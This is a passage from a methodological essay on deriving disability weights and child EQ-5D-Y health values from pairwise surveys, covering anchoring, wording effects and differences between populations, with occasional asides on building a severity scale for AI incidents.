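The weights ranged from 0.003 for the long-term effects of a treated fracture to 0.756 for acute schizophrenia, and about a quarter were below 0.05. Salomon and colleagues found that very different populations largely agreed. In every survey except the one in Bangladesh, the latent scores correlated at 0.9 or higher with those from the combined data, while Bangladesh's correlated at 0.75. Even the highly educated web sample and the sample from Tanzania, where people had the least schooling, correlated at 0.89.

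The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation went further in its summary of *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, announcing "a nearly universal construct of human health". Nord called the claim of international agreement overstated, and Kaufman gives one reason to doubt it, which is that the correlations compare unanchored scores. If Indonesians thought the worst conditions were 10% as bad as death and Peruvians thought they were 90% as bad, the two countries' scores could still be perfectly correlated. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether countries make similar trade-offs between death and disability, because the household surveys had no equivalence questions.

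*How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a later survey that asked 37,318 people in Japan both kinds of question. The resulting weights correlated highly with the global ones, but 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two. Two groups' weights can therefore correlate highly even when their ratios differ greatly, so developers of a severity scale meant to express ratios should report how far those ratios differ between groups.

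### What rewording changed in 2013

The 2013 revision added 30,660 respondents from a replication in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) combined the old and new answers to estimate weights for 235 health states. For health states in both versions, the old and new weights correlated at 0.992.

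The exceptions were mostly among the 30 states whose descriptions the researchers had rewritten, often because the originals omitted something important. Two weights rose more than sixfold, although the medical conditions were the same. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 after the researchers added difficulty in communicating and relating to other people to the description. The weight for a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after they added incontinence.

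Rewording also corrected an implausible ranking. In 2010, losing both arms had a weight of 0.044 with treatment, lower than the 0.130 for losing one arm. In 2013, the weights with treatment were 0.123 for both arms and 0.039 for one.

The revision also tested how stable the answers were. When 7,810 people saw the same pair as their first and last question, 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This would be expected if people chose the answer they really favoured about 82% of the time. That is adequate for averages over hundreds of thousands of answers, but it suggests that some of the disagreement that determines the distances comes from individuals answering inconsistently. Duration mattered surprisingly little. The scores were almost the same whether people imagined both conditions lasting a week or a lifetime, with a correlation of 0.981.

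The European surveys included equivalence questions for anchoring, but a separate analysis suggested that the answers were not valid, so Salomon and colleagues reused the 2010 answers. Although the number of respondents had doubled, the link between their pairwise choices and death still depended on the original web survey.

The weights in the study's 2021 round had the same basis. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes them as coming from the same nine countries and open web survey, and as anchored with equivalence questions.

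### Is blindness a loss of health?

The weight for blindness fell from 0.600 in the 1990s version of the study to 0.195 in the 2010 version, below the 0.221 for severe acute neck pain. Flinders University reported that vision experts were campaigning for a reassessment, and that one of them, Hugh Taylor, said the weight "didn't pass the common sense test". In *Does blindness count?* (Braithwaite, Taylor and colleagues, 2017), several of these experts were still asking why estimates disagreed so much, and whether being blind is 17% or 60% as bad as being dead.

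The vision experts blamed inadequate descriptions, but Nord thought the question was at fault. In everyday language, a blind person is not ill, so someone asked who is healthier may choose a blind person over someone with a bad neck, even if they would much rather have a bad neck than be blind. The same could be true of deafness, infertility and paralysis.

Mathers and Stevens tested this idea by describing all 220 states on six dimensions, such as mobility, pain and thinking, and picking out 32 lasting conditions that people might not think of as ill health. These conditions had significantly lower weights than their effects on daily functioning would predict. The older expert weights showed no such gap. Mathers and Stevens then used the other 188 states to predict what the 32 weights should have been.

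| Condition | Before 2010 | 2010 | WHO prediction | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.600 | 0.195 | 0.338 | 0.187 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.281 | 0.215 |
| Profound intellectual disability | 0.760 | 0.157 | 0.444 | 0.200 |
| Primary infertility | 0.180 | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0.008 |

WHO adopted the predicted weights for vision loss, hearing loss, intellectual disability and infertility in its own estimates. The test supports Nord but is not conclusive, because WHO's staff chose the 32 conditions and wrote most of the six-part descriptions. The 2013 results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Better wording moved the weight for hearing loss most of the way to WHO's prediction, even though the question was still who is healthier. The weight for infertility, whose description did not change, stayed near zero, and probably no description of its effects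 on daily functioning would raise it much. The revision did not test the vision experts' explanation, because the description of blindness was not among the 30 that changed.

Salomon and colleagues accept that asking about health rather than welfare may partly explain the low weight for blindness, but they defend the choice. Welfare depends on circumstances such as disability insurance, so the same injury can harm one person's welfare much more than another's. They expected people in different countries to agree more about health than about welfare. Seeking such agreement is reasonable for a study meant to produce one set of weights for the whole world.

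However, welfare seems more relevant than health for deciding what to do. Someone involved in the 2010 work argued this in a comment on Kaufman's post, saying that people do not consider an infertile person much less healthy but agree that infertility makes life worse, and that this effect on life is what should count. The designers of an AI incident scale would have to ask which incident is worse, not which harms health more, because fraud and privacy breaches may not affect health. They could not assume that people would agree as closely on this as they did about health.

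The word "healthier" does not keep out moral judgments either. The 2010 weight for heroin dependence was 0.641, above terminal cancer at about 0.51. Unlike most others, the descriptions of drug dependence named the cause. Mathers and Stevens report an experiment by Salomon in which people judged someone who becomes tired and irritable and sometimes gets headaches when a substance wears off. The weight was 0.018 if the substance was coffee, 0.064 if it was medication, and 0.198 if it was an illegal, addictive drug. When the description of heroin dependence referred only to "medication", its weight fell to 0.34. The study kept the higher weight, partly because experts argued that people can infer the severity of the effects from a drug's name. That may be true, but the effects in the coffee experiment were identical, and the weight still rose elevenfold. Descriptions of AI incidents could have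 the same problem if they name an unpopular company or mention that the victim was careless.

### The Cape Town survey

In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) doubted that the 2010 study had included enough people from poor communities, since more than half its respondents came from the web survey. They used the 2010 study's descriptions and software to interview 677 people in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town. Each person compared 15 pairs drawn from 51 health states.

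The resulting weights correlated only moderately with the global ones (R² = 0.44). An untreated broken forearm had a weight of 0.488, about ten times its global weight, and an untreated leg amputation had a weight of 0.504, about three times its global weight. Severe intellectual disability had the lowest weight, 0.040. Neethling and colleagues conclude that people in Lavender Hill cared more about physical mobility than about mental functioning, and that preferences about health are not all universal.

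Some of the results look more like confusion than a difference in values. Moderate vision loss was rated worse than blindness, and borderline intellectual disability, at 0.304, was rated far worse than the severe form. With about 400 judgments per state, chance is unlikely to explain a reversal that large. Perhaps people misunderstood some of the descriptions. If so, the survey's low correlation is weaker evidence of different local values than it appears. The survey is also evidence that the method does not work equally well everywhere, and Neethling and colleagues call for less demanding questions.

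Neethling and colleagues tried to anchor their scores using time trade-offs instead of equivalence questions. For ten conditions, they asked people whether they would accept a shorter life in full health over ten years with the condition. The anchoring failed because the resulting weights were negatively correlated with the latent scores, so using them would have made the worst conditions look the mildest. They discarded these weights and anchored their scores to the published weights from the 2010 study.

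## Later health studies that used known weights as reference cases

Neethling and colleagues took their fallback method from a much larger European survey, reported by Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. The answers meant to link the survey's latent scores to death were too noisy, so Haagsma and colleagues used already published weights as reference cases. This is the closest precedent for anchoring AI harm comparisons to calibrated cases, because the survey then supplies only judgments of which condition is worse.

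The survey ran in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden in autumn 2013 and covered 255 health states. Of these, 172 kept their descriptions from the 2010 Global Burden of Disease study, 33 had amended descriptions, 43 were new, and 7 were included only for experiments. People who saw the same pair of health states twice gave the same answer about three times in four, and each country's latent scores correlated at 0.94 or higher with the scores from all four countries combined.

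### Answers that barely depended on the numbers

The survey also asked the 2010 study's equivalence question about 28 of the conditions. Respondents chose between preventing 1,000 rapid deaths and preventing 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 cases of a lifelong condition. Anyone whose weight for the condition lies between 0.1 and 0.67 should switch from preventing the deaths to preventing the condition between 1,500 and 10,000 cases.

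Raising the number of cases from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share of respondents who chose to prevent them by only 12 percentage points among the least educated, 16 points in the middle group and 19 points among the most educated. The answers also differed little between mild and severe conditions.

Haagsma and colleagues suspect that many people answered at random. If half the respondents do so, the differences between numbers of cases and between conditions shrink by half. The 2010 web respondents gave much sharper answers, but nearly all of them had higher education, compared with 25% in the European survey, and they had sought out the survey themselves.

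In the Japanese survey described in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, about half the respondents chose each programme, however severe the condition. Education is probably not the main reason, since 46% had a university degree. The researchers put more weight on motivation, because the 2010 respondents were volunteers interested in the subject, while members of the Japanese panel earned points for completing questionnaires.

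*Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) still anchored to such answers in one of its four models. In that model, all 220 conditions shared with the 2010 study got weights between 0.2 and 0.5, with mild anaemia at 0.236 and an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck at 0.421. If people give nearly the same answer about every condition, the anchored weights will be nearly the same too.

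### Reading weights off a curve

Haagsma and colleagues therefore discarded their equivalence answers and proceeded as follows:

1. They estimated a latent score for every condition from the pairwise answers, using probit regression.
2. For the 172 conditions with unchanged descriptions, they converted the published 2010 weights to logits, as the 2010 study had done.
3. They fitted a smooth curve that predicts the logit from the latent score.
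4. They read a logit off the curve for every condition, including the new ones.
5. They converted each logit back into a weight between 0 and 1.

The curve comes from loess, or local regression. To find the curve's height at a given latent score, loess fits a simple line or curve mainly to the reference cases with similar scores, giving the nearest ones the most influence. It repeats this along the scale. The 2010 study fitted a single straight line between latent scores and logits, whereas a loess curve can be steep in one part of the scale and shallow in another. This flexibility requires many reference cases, because each stretch of the curve depends mainly on those nearby. With 172 reference cases, the curve explained 80% of the variance.

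Concussion, one of the new conditions, got a weight of 0.104. Moderate angina got 0.103, so people must have judged the two about equally unhealthy. But the published weight for moderate angina was 0.066. The curve gives both conditions the weight implied by the trend among all the reference cases in that part of the scale, rather than copying the weight of the nearest one.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 200 random sets of latent scores, using each score's estimate and standard deviation, and fitted a curve to each set. From each curve they drew 200 values for every condition's weight. The middle 95% of the resulting 40,000 values for each condition form its uncertainty interval.

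The final weights ranged from 0.004, for mild anaemia and mildly impaired distance vision, to 0.677, for severe multiple sclerosis. For 141 of the 172 reference conditions, the new weight fell within the 2010 study's uncertainty interval. The weight for a recently broken pelvis dropped the most, from 0.390 to 0.205.

### Which errors carry over

With so many reference cases, an error in one published weight has little effect. Researchers can also leave out a case whose original description was faulty, as Haagsma and colleagues did with treated spinal cord injury. Its 2010 description had omitted incontinence, and using the curve raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.298.

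An error shared by all the reference cases carries over in full to the new weights. Suppose the 2010 web respondents understated how bad every condition is, relative to death, by half. The curve would then be fitted to weights half as large as they should be, and every weight read from it would be too small by the same proportion. A good fit would not reveal the error, because it only shows that the new scores match the old weights on which conditions are worse, and roughly by how much.

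The simulation behind the uncertainty intervals varies the latent scores and the curve, but it apparently treats the published weights as exact. As a result, some new weights look more certain than the weights they depend on. For a crush injury, the European interval runs from 0.112 to 0.169, while the interval in the 2013 revision of the global weights, which used the equivalence answers directly, runs from 0.089 to 0.189. Designers of a severity scale could avoid this by also drawing random values for the reference weights in each round of the simulation.

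Other studies also reuse borrowed weights. *Campylobacter* is a common cause of food poisoning, and *A systematic review of the methodological considerations in Campylobacter burden of disease* lists national studies from Japan, Belgium and Germany that used the European weights. These studies' estimates therefore depend, at two removes, on how visitors to a website weighed deaths against lifelong illness.

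### Placing mercury poisoning among familiar conditions

Small-scale gold miners use mercury to extract gold from ore, and many breathe in the vapour. Chronic mercury poisoning had no disability weight, so an earlier estimate for Zimbabwe used 0.18, an old weight for alcohol dependence. Steckling, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2017), in *Disability Weights for Chronic Mercury Intoxication Resulting from Gold Mining Activities*, set out to measure weights for a moderate and a severe case.

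Their survey was much smaller. They emailed 211 researchers who had published on mercury or on disability weights, and asked them to pass the invitation on. The 105 people who finished the questionnaire were mostly European public health researchers and epidemiologists. Only six called themselves mercury experts, and only ten had ever seen someone with mercury poisoning. Each person answered ten pairwise questions, which gave about 1,000 answers in total.

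Steckling and colleagues presented the two mercury cases alongside 16 familiar conditions, from a mild vision disorder to quadriplegia. They chose conditions that covered the whole range of severity and already had descriptions in a similar style, with specific symptoms followed by a standard profile of attributes such as mobility, pain and anxiety. Three of the conditions involved alcohol, which let them test the assumption behind the borrowed weight.

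These descriptions came from older European and Dutch projects, so the researchers had to match them to the conditions in the 2013 global study. One researcher graded how similar each pair of descriptions was, and the others checked the grades. Eight conditions were highly comparable and three moderately so, and these eleven became the reference cases. Four others matched poorly, and diabetes had no match. The researchers then fitted a loess curve through the eleven weights, plus two artificial points near 0 and 1 that kept the curve within the scale.

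They also tried three other ways of producing the weights:

| Method | Moderate poisoning | Severe poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Curve through eleven published weights | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Straight line through deafness (0.215) and quadriplegia (0.589) | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Direct rating on a scale from 0 to 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Straight line through deafness (0.215) and quadriplegia (0.82) | 0.54 | 0.94 |

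In the last row, one reference weight changes, with the value for quadriplegia coming from the direct ratings instead of the global study. The pairwise answers are the same as in the first two rows. On the latent scale, moderate poisoning is 1.02 units milder than quadriplegia and severe poisoning is 0.45 units worse. With quadriplegia at 0.589, the straight line rises by about 0.17 per unit and puts severe poisoning at 0.66, about two-thirds as bad as death. With quadriplegia at 0.82, the line rises by 0.27 per unit and puts severe poisoning at 0.94, almost as bad as death.

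The direct ratings are weak evidence for that change. Individual ratings of quadriplegia implied weights from 0.10 to 1.00, even though the question gave the position of deafness on the scale. The researchers excluded six answers that rated quadriplegia as milder than deafness, presumably because those respondents had misread the question.

All four methods gave moderate poisoning a weight more than twice the borrowed 0.18. The results supported the comparison with alcohol more than the borrowed weight, since moderate poisoning was close to established alcoholism, which had a weight of 0.31 in the main analysis.

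### Matching the descriptions

A reference case works only if people judge the same condition that the published weight describes. In the mercury study, the weights from the curve and the published weights fell within each other's uncertainty intervals for six of the eight highly comparable conditions, but for none of the three moderately comparable ones. With so few cases this could be chance, but poor matches would produce the same pattern.

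Two of the reference weights also seem to belong to more severe conditions than the ones named. Steckling and colleagues list mild dementia at 0.377 and mildly impaired distance vision at 0.031. In the 2013 weights, as reprinted in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, those figures belong to moderate dementia and moderately impaired vision, while the mild forms have weights of 0.069 and 0.003. Perhaps the researchers chose the moderate forms because they matched their descriptions better, then mislabelled them in the table. If they instead used the wrong weights by mistake, two of the eleven reference weights are too high, by factors of about five and ten. Two such errors would hardly matter among 172 reference cases, but the vision disorder was the mildest condition in this study, so its weight had a large influence on the bottom of the curve.

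Scatter among the reference cases can also compress the scale, because a smooth curve fitted through scattered points tends to span a narrower range than the points themselves. The eleven published weights run from 0.031 to 0.658, a 21-fold range, but the weights that the curve assigns to the same conditions run only from 0.081 to 0.560, a sevenfold range. Anyone who needs meaningful ratios between mild and severe harms should check for this compression.

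### Beyond the outermost reference case

Respondents judged severe mercury poisoning to be worse than both quadriplegia and severe depression, one of which Steckling and colleagues had expected to be the worst condition on their list. Its latent score therefore lay outside the range of the reference cases. The uncertainty interval for moderate poisoning, which had reference cases on either side, runs from 0.26 to 0.48. For severe poisoning it runs from 0.19 to 0.91, roughly from the weight of a mild drinking problem to nearly that of death. The artificial points at the ends of the scale could not help much because they were not based on survey answers.

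The researchers said they should have included something worse than severe poisoning, which would have been better than relying on a formula to extend the scale. On the steeper of the two straight lines, a condition just 0.7 units worse than quadriplegia would have a weight above 1, making it worse than death. A logit curve keeps the weight below 1 but provides no more evidence about where such a condition belongs.

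Even in a large study, weights are less certain at the edge of the scale. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 people about 210 health states. The worst state, admission to intensive care, had a weight of 0.741, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.92. Severe multiple sclerosis had a weight of 0.599 and an interval little more than half as wide.

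### Differences between populations

The Dutch researchers wanted weights that reflected Dutch views, because the country's burden-of-disease studies still used weights from 1997. They left out the equivalence questions because these had worked badly elsewhere, and they fitted a loess curve to the 2013 global weights.

This procedure can show that Dutch people rank a condition differently from the rest of the world, but not that they consider illness in general worse relative to death, since that would not change their answers about which of two people is healthier. Haagsma and Charalampous acknowledge that their weights contain no Dutch trade-offs between illness and death. The similarity of the median weights in the Dutch and European studies (0.103 and 0.122) is also not very informative, because both studies calibrated their scales on closely related sets of weights.

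The Dutch weight still fell outside the European uncertainty interval for 76 of the 140 conditions in both studies. Haagsma and Charalampous suggest that Dutch preferences differ from those in other countries, or that the pandemic changed them. Both are possible, but the European intervals may also be too narrow. If they ignore the uncertainty in the reference weights, that alone would put more Dutch weights outside them.

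The Japanese researchers used a straight line to anchor their latent scores to the 2010 study's equivalence answers, rather than to its finished weights. Their link to death therefore still came from outside the country, as in the Dutch study, but their weights differed greatly from the global ones. Losing a toe had a weight of 0.080 in Japan and 0.006 in the global study, and losing a finger had 0.063 against 0.005. Injuries and sensory loss generally had higher weights in Japan, while mental disorders had lower ones. An older study of 14 countries had also found that Japanese respondents ranked amputation and blindness relatively high and depression relatively low, which makes a real difference in values more plausible.

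Some of the other differences probably come from wording. In Japan, a moderate infection had a weight of 0.424 and a severe one 0.242, which the researchers suspect is due to translation. In the Netherlands, moderate dementia was rated slightly worse than severe dementia. A larger sample does not solve this problem, since the 468,541 respondents in a Chinese study rated complete hearing loss as less bad than severe hearing loss (Hampton, Haigh and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to the editor*). Anchoring cannot correct such a reversal, because a curve that rises with the latent score preserves the respondents' ordering.

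The best evidence on how much the choice of anchor matters comes from Anhui province in China. The national study had anchored its scores to Chinese equivalence answers. In *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2023) instead anchored scores for Anhui by fitting a curve to the 2013 global weights. They analysed 39,446 questionnaires from the province, including the 6,258 that the national study had used for it. For the two mildest conditions, mild anaemia and mildly impaired distance vision, the national study's weights for Anhui were about three times as high as theirs. They suspect that the anchoring caused the difference, but they had no equivalence answers for the province to confirm this. Their weights still correlated at 0.989 with the national ones.

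Weights anchored to local equivalence answers can still span a range similar to the global one. *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China* reports a survey of 5,750 people that used respondents' own equivalence answers as anchors and obtained weights from 0.005 to 0.699.

### Including death among the options

Ock and colleagues tried to avoid both equivalence questions and borrowed weights. They added "full health" and "being dead" to the list of conditions, so respondents sometimes compared an illness with one of these. They then converted the latent scores into predicted probabilities and rescaled them so that full health was 0 and death was 1. This method is attractive because respondents only make pairwise comparisons, which are easier than equivalence questions.

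The resulting weights are far higher than those of the other studies, as the figures for a crush injury like the warehouse worker's show:

| Study | Source of the anchor | Range of weights | Worst divided by mildest | Crush injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haagsma and colleagues (Europe) | 2010 weights | 0.004–0.677 | 169 | 0.138 |
| Haagsma and Charalampous (Netherlands) | 2013 weights | 0.007–0.741 | 106 | 0.088 |
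| *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* | 2010 equivalence answers | 0.004–0.707 | 177 | 0.185 |
| Ock and colleagues (South Korea) | Full health and death | 0.084–0.912 | 11 | 0.325 |

In the Korean weights, the worst condition is only 11 times as bad as the mildest. One of the health states described a person with no problems in mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or mood. Its weight should have been close to 0, but it was 0.116, higher than the 0.095 for gum disease.

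Ock and colleagues preferred this model partly because its weights were spread most evenly between 0 and 1. That is a weak reason, since the severities of 220 conditions need not be evenly spread, and most may well be mild. A better reason is that the weights for hearing loss rose steadily from mild to complete, unlike those in the 2010 study. The pairwise answers therefore seem sound, and the problem is how the model turned them into weights. A predicted probability reflects how often people would choose one condition over another, so a weight of 0.325 does not mean that Koreans consider a crush injury a third as bad as death.

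## Child health values in EQ-5D: many comparisons and a few anchors

Health economists who value children's health ask one group of people for the comparisons and another for the anchors. They use EQ-5D-Y-3L, the children's version of the EuroQol Group's EQ-5D questionnaire, which describes health on five dimensions: mobility, looking after oneself, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. Each dimension has three levels, from no problems to a lot of problems, so there are 243 possible health states. A five-digit code gives the levels in that order, from 11111 for full health to 33333 for the worst state. A child with code 12321 has some trouble washing or dressing, a lot of trouble with school and play, and some pain.

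Agencies that decide which treatments to fund want a value for every code, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. They multiply this value by the years a patient spends in that state to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which measure health gained much as DALYs measure health lost. A value of 0.7 corresponds to a severity weight of 0.3, or 30% of the way from full health to death.

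Under EuroQol's 2020 international protocol, summarised in *Valuing EQ-5D-Y*, 1,000 adults choose between two health states in each of 15 pairs, and another 200 adults value ten states in an interview. Both groups answer for an imaginary 10-year-old. The pairs include neither death nor how long a state lasts, so reluctance to shorten a child's life cannot distort the weight given to pain relative to immobility. Respondents say which state they prefer rather than who is healthier, which avoids Nord's objection to the wording of the Global Burden of Disease surveys.

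### Trading years of life for health

The interviews use a method called time trade-off. The respondent compares ten years in a health state, such as 12321, with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state has a value of 7/10, or 0.7.

This question has no answer if the respondent thinks the state is worse than being dead, because even zero years of full health would then be better than ten years in the state. The interviewer therefore adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones, and compares this longer life with x years of full health. If the two seem equally good at x = 6, the ten years in the bad state have cancelled out four healthy years. The value is −0.4 and the weight is 1.4. In general:

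value = x / 10, for states better than dead

value = (x − 10) / 10, for states worse than dead

The lowest possible answer is −1, but some people might go lower if they could. Analysts allow for this with a Tobit model, which treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or less". In *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 16.5% of the answers were negative and 4.2% were exactly −1. The correction lowered the average value of the worst state from −0.232 to −0.258.

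In time trade-off, respondents can rate a health state as worse than death, which the logit formula in the Global Burden of Disease study does not allow.

### Joining the two sets of answers

The analysis of the pairs resembles the Bradley-Terry model, except that a state's latent score is the sum of separate scores for its problems. In *An Australian Value Set for the EQ-5D-Y-3L* (Pan, Roudijk and colleagues, 2025), the scores estimated from the choices of 1,002 adults were 0.409 for some trouble washing or dressing, 2.615 for a lot of trouble with usual activities, and 2.211 for some pain. State 12321 has these three problems and no others, so it scores 5.235. The worst state scores 15.385.

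Full health scores 0 because it has no problems to add up, so nobody needs to compare it with anything. This avoids the infinite score that a harmless case gets when each case is scored separately.

The simplest way to turn latent scores into weights is to rescale them so that the worst state gets its trade-off weight. With s for a latent score and w for a weight:

w = s × (w_worst / s_worst)

The 268 Australians who did the interviews gave the worst state an average value of 0.068 after the Tobit correction, which is a weight of 0.932. State 12321 then has a weight of 5.235 × 0.932 / 15.385, or 0.317.

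Mapping uses the trade-off weights of several states and fits a line through them:

w = a + b × s

Pan and colleagues had trade-off values for 52 states. With a fixed at 0, the best slope was 0.0558, which gives state 12321 a weight of 0.292. They also fitted a line with a free constant. The three methods give these weights:

| State | Latent score | Worst-state rescaling | Mapping, a = 0 | Mapping, a free |
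|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12111 (mildest) | 0.409 | 0.025 | 0.023 | −0.002 |
| 12321 | 5.235 | 0.317 | 0.292 | 0.283 |
| 33333 (worst) | 15.385 | 0.932 | 0.858 | 0.881 |

Switching from worst-state rescaling to mapping with a = 0 lowers every weight by about 8%. Both methods multiply all the latent scores by a single number, so the worst state stays 2.9 times as bad as 12321 and only the comparison with death changes. Letting the constant a vary changes the ratios, but a child with some trouble washing or dressing is then rated slightly better off than a child in full health.

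Pan and colleagues chose the line with a = 0, partly because it explained 97% of the variance, compared with 84% for the line with a free constant. That comparison is misleading because software usually measures variance around zero when a line has no constant and around the average when it has one. The typical errors of the two lines were almost identical, at 0.0807 and 0.0808. Their better reason is that the line with a = 0 more closely fits mild states, which are the most common.

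A hybrid model estimates the weights from both sets of answers at once. It assumes that the same weights lie behind the choices and the trade-offs:

P(i judged worse than j) = F(θ × (w_i − w_j))

trade-off weight of i = w_i + error

F is the normal or logistic curve, and θ converts a difference in weight into a distance on the latent scale. The analyst finds the weights and θ that make the full set of answers most likely.

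The Australian study also shows how anchoring removes the effect of noise. A statistical check suggested that 35% of the online respondents had answered the choice questions at random. Allowing for them made the latent scale 65% longer but hardly changed the relative importance of the dimensions. Rescaling the values so that the worst state sits at its anchor cancels this lengthening completely.

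### Which method predicts best

Rowen, Brazier and Van Hout (2014) made the first detailed comparison in *A Comparison of Methods for Converting DCE Values*, using an asthma questionnaire with five dimensions and five levels. They interviewed 307 people, who valued 99 states by time trade-off, and 263 people returned a postal survey with pairwise choices. Two of the eight pairs in each survey compared a severe state with immediate death, which allowed a fourth method that set the weight of death to 1 using the choices alone.

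Rowen and colleagues measured how far each method's predictions were from the average trade-off values. The table shows the mean absolute error in their study and in the two later ones.

| Study | States valued by trade-off | Worst-state rescaling | Mapping | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowen and colleagues | 99 | 0.075 | 0.054–0.057 | 0.052–0.067 |
| Pan and colleagues | 52 | 0.070 | 0.065–0.066 | not tested |
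| Wong and colleagues | 10 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Rescaling on the worst state has the largest error in all three studies, but this result was almost guaranteed in the Hong Kong and Australian studies, because mapping fits the line with the smallest squared error on a set of states and both studies tested the methods on those same states. The asthma study has a fairer test, in which Rowen and colleagues fitted the line to only ten states. Its error across all 99 states was 0.057, compared with 0.054 when they fitted it to all 99. A model fitted directly to all the trade-off answers had an error of 0.056, so ten reference cases were about enough to predict the other values.

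Ten states were not enough to determine the length of the scale. The slope was 0.142 with ten states and 0.118 with 99, so the line fitted to ten states makes the difference between a mild and a severe state 20% larger. This hardly affects the average error because the constant also changed. Anyone who needs meaningful ratios should therefore compare the slopes as well as the errors.

Anchoring through the choices about death had the largest error, 0.093. Adding up the published coefficients gives the worst asthma state a weight of 0.85 by this method, compared with 0.57 when its trade-off value is the anchor. Rowen and colleagues point out that many people never judge any state worse than death. The share was 15% in a British study of the adult EQ-5D and 66% for another questionnaire. For these people, the choices show only that death is worse, not by how much, as is usual with unanimous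 votes.

The error does not always go in the same direction. *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments* reports a study of 400 people in Barcelona in which anchoring through death gave smaller weights than rescaling with trade-off values. Another option is to state in each pair how long the child would live, so that people trade health against length of life when they choose. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods*, Yu, Roudijk and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this to a newer, five-level child questionnaire and allow for the possibility that people do not value every future year equally.

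Rescaling and mapping preserve the relative importance that the choices give to each problem, while a hybrid model can change it. Wong and colleagues consider this a drawback of the hybrid, because differences between the two samples could affect the result. But the choices can also contain errors, as in the asthma study, where they implied that having a few symptoms from air pollution was better than having none. Rescaling kept this error, with a weight of −0.055 for the symptoms. The hybrid model reduced the weight to −0.009 when it included the trade-off values of all 99 states, but only to −0.051 when it included ten. A hybrid can therefore reduce errors in the comparisons, but only with many more anchors than fitting a simple line requires.

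The zero point of a severity scale, which represents no harm, also needs attention. Rowen and colleagues concede that a person with no asthma symptoms may not be in full health, although their scale treats the two as the same. *Preference-based scoring algorithm to estimate societal utilities*, which covers cognitive impairment in schizophrenia, uses measured trade-off values for both the best and the worst state instead of assuming that the best state is worth 1.

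### How much the anchors themselves vary

The choice between rescaling and mapping matters less than the trade-off answers. In Hong Kong, the worst state has a value of −0.258 with rescaling and −0.200 with mapping. The first figure has a standard error of 0.035, so sampling error alone could explain a gap of that size.

Differences between countries are much larger. Wong and colleagues list values for the worst state ranging from −0.691 in Slovenia to 0.289 in Indonesia. As weights, these are 1.69 and 0.71, so the same state is rated more than twice as bad, relative to death, in Slovenia as in Indonesia. They suggest that people in Asia may find severe states more tolerable than Europeans do, since the values for mainland China, Indonesia and Japan are all positive. But the values for Australia (0.142) and the United States (0.079) are also positive. Some of the spread may come from the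 method, because Slovenia, Spain and Belgium anchored on the worst state alone and all have very low values. But if the method's effect was as small as in Hong Kong, it explains little of the gap.

People within a country also disagree, most of all about the worst health state. Anchoring the scale by rescaling on that state makes every weight depend on the answers that vary most. In *Estimating a UK EQ-5D-Y-3L Value Set Using a Stakeholder-Informed Protocol*, Rivero-Arias, Campbell and colleagues (2026) had 204 British adults value 28 states. Values for the mildest state had a standard deviation of 0.046, while values for the worst state averaged −0.159 with a standard deviation of 0.644.

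Mapping spreads the risk over more states, but it can fit the most severe end of the scale badly. The Australian line gives the worst state a value of 0.142, although the interviews gave 0.068. Pan and colleagues note that 33333 was the only very severe state among their 52, so the milder ones largely determined the line. They suggest including more severe states. Their result also depends on excluding the 18% of answers that respondents flagged on review as not reflecting their preferences. Keeping those answers would have raised the worst state's value from 0.142 to 0.174.

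### Whose judgment fixes the anchors

In these interviews, adults decide how much of a child's life, not their own, they would give up to spare the child pain, and many are reluctant to give up any. The title of an interview study by Åström, Conte and colleagues (2022), *'Like holding the axe on who should live or not'*, gives some idea of how the task can feel.

This reluctance raises the values of bad states and so lowers their weights. An Australian time trade-off study for adults put the worst state at −0.217, compared with 0.142 for children. Restoring someone from the worst state to full health for a year therefore gains 1.22 QALYs for an adult and 0.86 for a child. The comparison is imperfect because the questionnaires and methods differ. Pan and colleagues conclude that treatments that extend children's lives will look relatively good and those that only relieve their symptoms relatively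 poor.

It is unclear whether adults consider ill health less bad for children. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* describes two earlier studies with conflicting results. Adults gave lower values for a child than for themselves when they rated states on a visual scale, but higher values for the child when they used time trade-off. The difference could therefore come from what people think about a child's death.

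Suppose someone thinks that a pain is equally bad for a child and an adult, but that a child's death is one and a half times as bad as an adult's. If the pain has a weight of 0.3 for the adult, it has a weight of 0.2 for the child, because the child's weight is measured against a worse death. The two weights are not comparable until somebody decides how the two deaths compare. Severity weights for AI incidents would have the same problem if designers used "one death" as a reference case without saying who had died.

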